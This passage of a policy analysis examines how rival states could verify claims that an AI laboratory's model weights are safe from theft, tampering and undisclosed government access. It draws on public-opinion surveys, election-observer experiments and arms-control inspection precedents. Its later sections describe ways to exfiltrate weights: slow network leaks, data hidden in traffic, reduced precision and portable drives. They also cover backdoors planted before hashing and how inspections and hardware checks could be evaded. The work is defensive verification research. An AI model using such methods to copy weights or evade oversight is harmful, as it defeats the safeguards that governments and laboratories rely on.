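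Before anyone enters a laboratory, scientists from rival countries could agree on what evidence would show that a storage system can withstand a leading intelligence service, and on which keys, logs and export records an honest government should be able to describe. A published standard signed by American and Chinese scientists would make it harder for either government to invent a new objection after an unwelcome audit.

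## Surveys: whom foreign publics believe

Most people abroad will judge an assurance by who vouches for it, so their existing opinions of governments and institutions matter. Pollsters have measured some of those opinions, and political scientists have tested whether outside endorsements change people's minds about wars and elections.

### Trust in regulators

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States, collected between January and April 2025, and of 3,605 Americans in March. The table shows the percentage who had "a lot" of trust or "some".

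| Where people live | Trust the United States | Trust China | Trust the EU | Trust their own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 33 | 23 | 71 | 70 |
| Britain | 37 | 24 | 56 | 57 |
| Australia | 30 | 15 | 59 | 65 |
| Japan | 41 | 7 | 43 | 41 |
| South Korea | 58 | 21 | 53 | 55 |
| India | 64 | 27 | 44 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 64 | 58 | 74 |
| Nigeria | 79 | 79 | 72 | 46 |
| Mexico | 24 | 38 | 35 | 50 |
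| United States | 44 | 13 | 43 | 44 |
| Median of all 25 countries | 37 | 27 | 53 | 55 |

A government can be much closer to the United States than its public is. Australia, Britain and Canada share more intelligence with the United States than almost any other countries do, yet only 30% to 37% of their people trusted it to regulate AI. The Australian government might therefore accept an American assurance that most Australians would doubt.

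A European co-signer would probably help an American assurance much more in some countries than in others. People trusted the EU more than the United States in 15 of the 24 other countries, including by 38 points in Germany and 29 in Australia. They trusted the United States more in eight, including India, Israel and Brazil, and the two tied in Hungary. Some of these gaps were only a point or two.

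People were most likely to trust their own government to regulate AI, with a median of 55%. Washington might persuade more Germans by including a German reviewer than by adding another of its usual partners. A Greek reviewer would achieve little in Greece, where only 22% trusted their own country to regulate AI.

Pew did not poll in China, so its figures leave out the main rival's public. They do show that a Chinese observer would start with a very different reputation in Jakarta than in Tokyo. But even a distrustful Japanese reader might be impressed if a Chinese observer unexpectedly vouched for an American laboratory.

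### What the answers measure

Effective regulation requires competence and effort, and a government can have both without being candid. A Mexican might expect Washington to regulate AI in its own interest and still believe that it keeps Chinese spies away from OpenAI's weights. The same person might not believe Washington when it denies having secret access to customers' queries. Pew's question cannot separate these beliefs, so it shows little about how many respondents think Washington would call an insecure laboratory secure.

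Whether people trust a country to regulate AI depends heavily on their general opinion of that country. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) shows that 57% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied by political leaning and age. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

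Many respondents also knew little about the technology. In India, 35% had heard nothing at all about AI and another 19% did not answer, yet 89% trusted their own country to regulate it. Elsewhere, more people said they were unsure. In Japan, 27% were not sure whether they trusted the United States on AI, and 37% were not sure about the EU. An endorsement might persuade these people more easily than those who have made up their minds.

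The figures are also getting old. According to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 still used Pew's 2025 medians. Pew did its interviews more than a year before Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* uses a newer survey, from February 2026, but it covered only Americans. It found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If foreigners' trust also depends on who is president, many of those who believed an assurance could stop believing it after an election, even if nothing had changed at the laboratory.

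### Second opinions on war

Experiments can show the effect of an endorsement because researchers randomly vary the information people receive. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical US military intervention in East Timor. Endorsement by an international institution raised support among people who valued that institution and among those who lacked confidence in the president. People who already trusted the president apparently had less need for an outside endorsement.

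That experiment combined the UN Security Council and NATO in a single endorsement, so it could not show which mattered. Grieco, Matsumura and Tago (2020), in *Unpacking the Cues*, separated them. In December 2017 they recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and described to them a plan by President Trump to protect civilians in northern Syria with 20,000 troops. There were four groups of about 200 people. Three read that the plan was backed by the Security Council, by NATO or by both, and the fourth read nothing about backing.

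Each kind of backing increased support, but backing from both institutions increased it no more than backing from either alone. Respondents seemed to care much more about whether there was any international approval than about how much there was. A home state with ten signatories may therefore persuade the public little more than it would with one. For a careful ministry, however, each independent signature is further evidence.

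The effect also depended on how much confidence people had in President Trump. Joint backing raised the estimated probability of approval by 24 percentage points among those "not very confident" in him and by 25 points among the "somewhat confident". Among people with full confidence or none at all, the estimated increases were only 8 and 7 points, small enough to be due to chance. In 2011, by contrast, people who lacked confidence had been especially receptive.

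The newer result suggests that an endorsement works best on people who are doubtful but still open to persuasion. If so, Washington's assurances would work less well in countries where many people distrust it completely. In a Pew survey, 42% of Turks and 39% of the French said they had no trust at all in the United States on AI. But the estimates come from only 276 people split over four levels of confidence, and one of the two statistical tests for the pattern was not significant at the usual threshold. The respondents were also Americans judging their own president, and distrust of a foreign government may work differently.

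An endorser's independence also seems to matter. Grieco and colleagues describe research by Terrence Chapman on real military disputes, in which Security Council approval raised presidents' poll ratings more when the Council's members usually voted differently from the United States. This fits the theory of biased advisers, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because unfriendly states may approve only the interventions that look justified to everyone.

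Two experiments in Japan come closer to the situation of a foreign public judging an American claim. According to Grieco and colleagues' summary of one of them, Matsumura and Tago's *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization* (2019), Japanese respondents reacted to the news that the United States had at least sought UN approval for using force. A government might similarly gain some credit abroad just by inviting reviewers, before they find anything.

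But supporting a war is different from believing a statement of fact. Security Council backing may reassure people that a war is legal or that other countries will contribute, without changing their view of the threat. In the Syria experiment, respondents with no confidence in Trump drew only one clear conclusion from joint backing, that partners would keep contributing.

Polls about the Fukushima water release require the same care. A South Korean might accept every measurement by the IAEA and still object that Japan had no right to release the water into a shared ocean. Opposition to the release is therefore a poor measure of distrust in the agency. To find out whether the IAEA's endorsement changed anyone's mind, pollsters would need to mention it to a random half of their respondents and then ask everyone whether the water was safe.

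### Observers in Tunisia

Election observers are a better parallel to co-signers, because people have to decide whether to believe an official result. Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, surveyed 1,107 Tunisians in the two weeks after the December 2014 presidential run-off. Interviewers rolled dice to decide what each person heard. Some heard nothing about observers. The others heard that observers from the United States, the EU, the Arab League, the African Union or Tunisia itself had monitored the vote at the Tunisian government's invitation. Interviewers then asked respondents whether they trusted the results and whether the results reflected the will of the people.

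On average, hearing about observers made no difference. Only hearing about the Arab League's observers made the election more credible, multiplying the odds of a more favourable answer by about 1.65 compared with hearing nothing. A difference that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if these observers had no effect, so the result is only suggestive. There was stronger statistical evidence that Arab League observers made the election more credible than American observers did.

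The people whose views changed were mostly those who had not backed the winner. His supporters were already almost certain that the election was fair. An assurance about a laboratory might likewise have most effect on people who had reason to doubt it, so the average effect across the population would be a poor guide.

Tunisians were more likely to see the Arab League's observers as both capable and unbiased than those from the United States, the African Union or Tunisia. Bush and Prather suggest that the League's observers seemed capable because a shared language and religion implied local knowledge, and unbiased because the League's members had backed different sides in the region's politics. Saudi Arabia, for instance, supported secularists, while Qatar supported Islamists. A panel that includes governments with opposing interests might seem neutral for the same reason, even if each member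 is biased.

The public had the most faith in the Arab League, though foreign experts often criticised its missions for lacking a standard method. A reviewer's popularity therefore doesn't prove that it can find problems. A home state could exploit this by choosing a co-signer that foreign audiences liked but that knew little about computer security.

Mentioning the other four groups of observers seemed to lower confidence in the election slightly, although the differences could easily be due to chance. It may have reminded people of fraud without convincing them that anyone had prevented it. Announcing that a body nobody trusts will review a laboratory might likewise lower confidence in the laboratory's security.

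Bush and Prather later found that capable and unbiased monitors also made elections more credible in the United States. In Georgia, such monitors did so only among people who were initially unsure about the election. Observers' conclusions also matter, though perhaps not much. In another Tunisian experiment, reported in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, Bush and Prather found a small but significant difference between the effects of observers' positive and negative statements.

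### Publics and intelligence services

Results like these do not apply to intelligence services. Most Tunisians knew little about the observers and probably judged them by where they came from. An intelligence service can employ engineers, recruit a laboratory's staff and try to break in. If Chinese intelligence has already copied a laboratory's weights, it knows the assurance is false, whoever signs it. If it has tried for years and failed, it has better evidence of good security than most certificates. It would also want to know exactly what access a co-signer had, which few members of the public would look for.

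Public opinion matters more when elected governments decide whether hospitals and schools may use a foreign model. A health minister whose own experts are satisfied with a model may still reject it if voters think it spies on them. Public support could also make it easier to approve a model that the experts distrust.

### An experiment on AI assurances

None of these experiments on wars and elections asked about AI. Researchers could directly test whom people believe about a foreign AI company's security by giving five random groups in each country the same description of an American laboratory and varying who vouches for it.

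| Group | What people read about the laboratory's security |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Home state alone | The American government says that foreign spies cannot steal the weights |
| Ally | The same, and British government experts examined the laboratory and agree |
| Rival's observer | The same, but the experts come from the Chinese government |
| Private body | The same, but the experts come from an independent evaluator |

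Everyone would then estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the weights were to be safe from theft. They would also rate how capable and how biased the experts seemed, as respondents did in Tunisia, and say whether their country's hospitals should use the model.

Respondents should give separate estimates for tampering and for secret access by the American government, neither of which the assurance mentions. If the assurance improved those estimates too, people would be reading far more into it than it contains. Researchers could check for another mistake by telling half the people in the last three groups that the experts had tested only the model's behaviour and never examined the company's defences. If that half were as impressed as the other, a home state could win trust abroad with reviews that had nothing to do with theft.

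The groups would need to be large. With 200 people in each, as in the Syria experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more in the share who believed the assurance. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 1,600 people per group, or about 8,000 per country. Germany, Japan, India and Indonesia would make a useful first set because their publics differ widely in how much they trust Washington and Beijing. A second version could describe a Chinese laboratory, with an American as the observer from the rival country, to test whether people apply the same standard to both countries.

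The Tunisian researchers described observers who had actually been present. An AI experiment would probably have to invent its reviews, so its researchers should tell respondents afterwards that the reviews were fictional. They could also run a smaller version with the civil servants who buy software for foreign ministries, health services and bank regulators. These officials are easier to reach than spies, and their answers would show whether people who read security reports for a living pay more attention to what the reviewers examined than to which country they came from.

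## Technical trials: what a rival's inspectors could check without learning secrets

Intelligence services and the ministries they advise will want to check an assurance for themselves, whoever signs it. But the trade-off between proving good conduct and staying secure limits how much a home state will show them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses this trade-off to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another could monitor it. The monitoring must catch cheating reliably enough that the first state prefers to comply, without revealing so much that the second would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

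These requirements can conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. To deter cheating, the inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching it, the point at which the expected gain (40% of 30) equals the expected loss (60% of 20). Suppose also that they can reach 60% only by entering rooms where they would learn secrets worth 25 to their own government. If the agreement is worth only 20 to that government, it will take the secrets and abandon the agreement. The first state expects this, so it refuses to let the inspectors into the rooms.

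The trade-off between verification and secrecy is unusually severe at an AI laboratory. An inspector can count missiles without working out how to destroy them, but to judge a laboratory's defences, an inspector has to look for ways through them. The host cannot cover up the sensitive parts, because those are what the inspector came to assess.

A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore hard to interpret. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection partly to hide that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. A home state might likewise turn inspectors away to hide that it has copied the weights, to hide weak defences, or to protect strong ones.

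Much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from what officials wrote at the time, and officials sometimes cite the risk of spying to avoid giving a more embarrassing reason. In the 1980s, the Soviet leadership concluded that its military opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

### Counting without looking inside

The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower inspections than Washington first wanted. The Americans initially proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations,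 but Washington judged that the inspections would catch enough.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On up to ten of them, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design but had to cover each one separately, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Rivals can therefore let each other's inspectors into very sensitive sites for years if the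 inspectors have a narrow question to answer.

But New START did not count warheads in storage, and it counted each bomber as one warhead although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Random checks are also much better at catching widespread cheating than isolated cheating. Ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile if one in ten carried too many warheads, but only a 2.5% chance if one in 400 did. Missing an isolated violation is more serious for AI labs, because a single stolen copy of a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, while a single extra warhead matters little.

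Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and halted inspections, so Washington had to rely on its own intelligence. In January 2025 the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The treaty expired in February 2026. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be able to rule out an extra copy of a file when American intelligence could not rule out a few extra warheads.

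Chemical inspectors are in a position closer to that of inspectors at an AI company, because they have to enter working sites full of unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can name the site to inspect. The head of the treaty's international organisation picks the team and may not include nationals of either state, though the accusing state can propose an observer. The host must allow as much access as it can, but under rules known as managed access it may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to testing for listed substances. It may also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to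 the suspected violation.

These rules would need changes before they could work for AI. The host may log off its computers, which are the main thing to inspect at an AI laboratory. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team in, which can give it five days to erase files. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but they cannot search people or their private cars, so someone could carry out a frontier model on a pocket-sized drive.

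### An instrument that both sides can trust

Britain and Norway have rehearsed inspections in the nuclear weapons industry, which is even more secretive than AI. Since 2007 they have studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. In a December 2010 exercise, Norwegians playing inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania visited Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which stood in for a site in "Torland". The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

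*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, describes a visit in which inspectors received no building plans and misunderstood what the building was for because the hosts described it ambiguously. The inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove nuclear material. The hosts also would not discuss how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not tell whether their seals would work on it. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would likewise be unable to rule out a hidden cable without a network diagram.

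The exercises showed that a host could admit foreigners to sensitive buildings without revealing its secrets. The two governments concluded that both sides should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit, because a cautious host who has to improvise will restrict almost everything.

They also built an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer. Plutonium gives off gamma rays in a pattern that depends on its mix of isotopes, which are forms of the element with different masses. The device uses this pattern to calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, compares it with a threshold, and shows pass or fail. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and on internationally recognised samples in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom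 still called it a research tool. They had not settled how to interpret its results on an unknown object in a working facility.

The inspector must trust what the measuring device displays, and the host must trust that it leaks nothing else. Each therefore wants to be the last to examine it in private. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) suggests a way around this. The two sides design the device together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspector then chooses one at random for the measurement and takes another home to dismantle.

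Suppose the host prepares ten copies and rigs five of them. The inspector has a 28% chance of using a rigged copy and dismantling an honest one, in which case the fraud succeeds. The chance of dismantling a rigged copy is 50%, and this exposes the fraud if dismantling always reveals the rigging. Rigging more or fewer copies would reduce the host's chance of success. The method depends on both sides guarding the copies after the choice, and MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understood the practicalities.

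*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes another design, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own component for communicating the result. To cheat, either side would have to subvert a component that the other side made.

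*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier, meaning that no inspector had been able to confirm that such a device worked as claimed. The paper's prototype uses a 1970s processor design and stores its secret reference data on a punched card, because simple parts are easier to check. In all 100 measurements of a plutonium ball, its readings were well within the limit for a pass. This shows that the prototype recognises a genuine item, but not that it would reject a clever fake.

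Inspectors and hosts can also come to distrust each other, even when they are close allies playing roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the monitoring team did not expect to explain why it wanted to test or reject a piece of equipment. The host team expected an equal say, partly because a botched test could wrongly suggest that the host had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and declined to answer, so the hosts began to doubt the monitors' sincerity.

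Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in another state's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to notice cheating. Washington and Beijing could gain that confidence from a good inspection instrument even if they had very little trust in each other.

### Sites, hashes and logs

No single instrument could measure whether an AI laboratory is secure, because security has no physical signature, as plutonium does. Inspectors would have to check narrower facts, starting with the home state's declaration of every site that holds a model's weights, including government sites such as Los Alamos, and the number of copies at each. Satellites can confirm that a large data centre exists, and inspectors could visit a random sample of the sites. These checks could show that the list is accurate but not that it is complete.

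The company would then publish a hash of each file of weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (128 in the version that Glaser and colleagues use). Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. In Glaser's system, the hash commits the host to its punched card without revealing the numbers on it. A published hash would likewise commit a company to one set of weights. If a trusted device computed the same string from the file a year later, the inspectors would know that nobody had altered the weights in between.

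The inspectors would also need to confirm that the file is the model customers use. Warhead inspectors face a similar difficulty, called the initialisation problem, because they must confirm that an object entering the system is what the host claims. Glaser and colleagues would let the inspector pick a reference warhead, perhaps straight from a missile. For an AI model, inspectors could run the hashed file on an isolated computer, put the same questions to it and to the public service, and compare the answers. The answers might differ slightly even if the weights are identical, because of how the computers carry out the arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this variation.

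Hashes can't reliably identify stolen copies, because a thief can change one of the model's numbers very slightly, which gives the file a different hash but leaves the model working just as well.

Inspectors could next check the access log, which records who opened the files, when, and from which machine. To protect old entries, the laboratory could add to each new entry a hash of the one before and deposit the latest hash with a foreign institution every day. Anyone who rewrote an old entry would then have to change every later one, and the new hashes would no longer match the deposits. The deposits would disclose no names or network details. Inspectors could later ask to read a random sample of entries with the employees' names covered. They would catch a falsified entry but miss an access that nobody logged.

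Hardware attestation could make unlogged access harder. A chip measures the software that starts on a machine and signs a report with a secret key, which the chip's manufacturer usually installs. If the signature is genuine and the report matches the agreed software, inspectors know that the machine started that software, without having to see the weights. The software might log every access and block any export of the weights.

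Baker and colleagues think security features built into AI chips could offer the most transparency about how people use those chips, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and suppliers that inspectors do not trust. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory might have to rely on a chip designed by an American company that could keep a copy of the key, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. The inspectors could take some chips home to dissect, as MacArthur and colleagues suggest for radiation detectors. But a modern AI chip is far more complicated than a punched-card reader, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an open research problem.

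### Ninety-three days through a narrow link

A limit on outbound data would be easier to check than the chips. Stealing a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) through a link that carries one megabit (a million bits) per second would take about 93 days, which would give the laboratory time to notice the theft. Through a link a thousand times as fast, it would take a little over two hours.

Inspectors could check such a limit without reading any of the data. They could trace every cable leaving the storage area, make sure each passes through a limiting device from a jointly designed batch, and try to send data faster than the limit allows. Their report need only state the total rate. As with the covers on New START's warheads, inspectors would get the answer to one agreed question while almost everything else stayed hidden. They would still learn where the cables run, so the host might let them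 trace only a random selection.

Commercial use makes the limit harder to keep. One megabit per second can carry roughly 23,000 words of text each second, but that may be too little for a popular service that also sends images and sound. If the company raised the limit to 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy out the whole file in about 22 hours. A thief who could hide stolen data in only 1% of that traffic would again need 93 days, so the laboratory would have to look for strange answers as well as cap the total. Thieves could also cut the 93 days to 46 by storing each number in the file at half the precision, usually with some loss of quality.

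Limits on network traffic would not stop a bribed technician from copying data onto a portable drive and carrying it out. A fast drive can record a terabyte in under 20 minutes. The host could search its staff and disable the ports on its machines, but foreign inspectors would need to watch the guards for months to know whether they did their job.

The limit also would not stop the home state from getting the weights. If an intelligence agency asked the company for them, staff could copy them onto a drive and hand it over, and the limiting device would record nothing unusual. The inspectors' finding that the link was slow would still be true, and it would be useful evidence about theft by outsiders, but it would be almost no evidence about undisclosed state access.

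### Attacks that a rival picks and a neutral team runs

China would most like to know whether an American AI lab could withstand attacks by a leading intelligence service. China has a service that could test this, but the United States would never let it attack OpenAI. China could instead propose a list of attacks for a neutral team to carry out, much as a state can name the site for a chemical weapons inspection without sending its own inspectors.

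Suppose China proposes 50 attacks, and the team draws ten by lot and announces only whether the laboratory withstood all ten. If the laboratory failed, China would know that at least one of its attacks works, but not which. If it passed, China should be somewhat reassured, although a laboratory vulnerable to five of the 50 would still pass 31% of the time. Running all 50 would remove the luck of the draw, but the team would have to do more work to trace a failure, and the laboratory would need more time to repair it.

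The home state would want the laboratory to fix any weakness before the team announced a failure. But if the team waited until the laboratory had passed a second round, nearly every laboratory would pass eventually, and the announcement would be weaker evidence of good security. The team could publish how many rounds each laboratory took to pass, which would help foreigners distinguish a strong laboratory from one that had needed several repairs.

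China would also have to reveal its proposed attacks to the team, and probably to the Americans once a test succeeded, so it would leave out its best methods. A pass would therefore cover only the attacks Beijing was willing to reveal, and a third government might learn more from the result than Beijing did.

Both sides would have to believe that the team is neutral. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle escape the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. In practice, the state under inspection may fear that spies will infiltrate the team, as American spies reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq. The other state may fear that the team will keep quiet about what it finds. Excluding both countries' nationals would help, but it would rule out many of the people who know most about frontier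 laboratories.

### How ready the tools are

Researchers have studied these tools mainly for a different purpose, checking that states obey rules about how they train and use AI. An agreement might require, for example, that a powerful model pass certain tests before wide release. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Like an information barrier, programs there could analyse secret data and release only agreed results.

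Harack and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing because they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres. But the five years start only when governments make the effort, and by then the laboratories will have replaced today's models several times.

Baker and colleagues divide the methods into six layers, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence. Their working paper, which had not been formally peer-reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews. The last column below applies the layers to laboratory security, which was not the paper's main subject.

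| Method | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues | Possible use for laboratory security |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some versions are common, but serious technical and supplier problems remain | Showing what software handles the weights |
| Taps on the links between chips | Possible to add to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware | Finding traffic that does not match the declared work |
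| Power meters and other sensors | Possible to add to existing chips, but technical problems remain | Finding large undeclared computations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready, with precedents, but of uncertain effect | Learning of a bribe, a cover-up or a secret copy |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents, but of uncertain effect | Finding contradictions about who had access |
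| National intelligence | Already in use and possible without the host's consent | Finding a theft or a copy, though other states may not believe the finding |

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are an example of the second method. Both sides vet these devices, which sit beside the chips, intercept data and compare it with the declared use. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the devices and chip features until researchers made substantial progress, because many of these technologies had not yet been built or tested under attack.

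The two studies reach similar conclusions, but they are not independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both. He also helped write the plan for four levels of AI audit. Governments would learn more from a trial in which hostile experts tried to defeat the equipment, and Baker and colleagues call for both pilot programmes and attacks of this kind.

A first trial could avoid secrets. Britain and Norway used harmless substitutes for plutonium when they began to develop their information barrier. American and Chinese engineers could likewise put the weights of a model that anyone can download behind a jointly designed limiting device, and invite each other's experts to try to extract them. A leak would harm neither side. The two teams would learn whether the device worked and whether they could agree on how to test it, though success on a quiet test network would be weaker evidence that the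 device would work on a busy commercial one.

The methods closest to being ready depend on people who know a secret and are willing to reveal it. They would work better against a scheme that needed many participants, such as a large hidden training project, than against a secret copy, which a few people could make and keep. A handful of Swiss officials kept the secret of Crypto AG in much the same way.

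### The copy that nobody can rule out

With all these tools in place, a rival could check parts of the claims about theft and tampering, but much less of the claim about state access.

| Claim | What a rival could check | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steal the weights | The limit on outbound data, resistance to chosen attacks, samples of the access log | Whether staff carry out drives, whether untested attacks work, whether a theft had already happened |
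| Nobody has tampered with the model | That the file has not changed since the company published its hash, and that customers seem to get the same model | Whether someone built in a backdoor before then |
| The home state has no undisclosed access | That declared sites and logged exports match the declaration | Whether there are copies at other sites or exports that nobody logged |

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium because removing any of it reduces the stock. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so inspectors cannot detect the copy by comparing stocks. They also cannot find it by looking for unusual sites, because it gives off no radiation and needs no special building.

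Inspectors could search for a secret copy, but not everywhere. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that the home state has one, equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places. If inspectors search 500 of them and find nothing, the ministry should lower its estimate only to 33%. In practice the drop should be even smaller, because a state would keep its copy at an intelligence site closed to foreigners, and would probably encrypt it so that a search turned up only random-looking data.

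Inspectors have a better chance of detecting heavy use of a secret copy. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that takes thousands of chips for months, which a government might need to run the model for a large army or to develop a successor. A rival might eventually gain some assurance that no secret computing on that scale was under way. But an agency could study a one-terabyte model, or use it in a few operations, with about a dozen high-end chips.

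The home state would also control the buildings, the guards and often the companies that make the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both governments are committed to their agreement, and explicitly exclude cases where one is not. Those cases include a state that has secretly copied the weights and denies it, so even a perfected version of their method would not establish whether such a denial was true.

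A home state could still make future secret copies harder to use. The company could encrypt the stored weights so that opening them requires keys from two parties, one of them foreign. An agency that copied the stored file would then need the foreign keyholder's help to read it. But the weights have to be decrypted whenever the model runs, and an agency with access to the running machines could copy them then. The foreign keyholder could also stop the company from restarting its own model. Washington might conceivably give that power to an ally, but not to Beijing.
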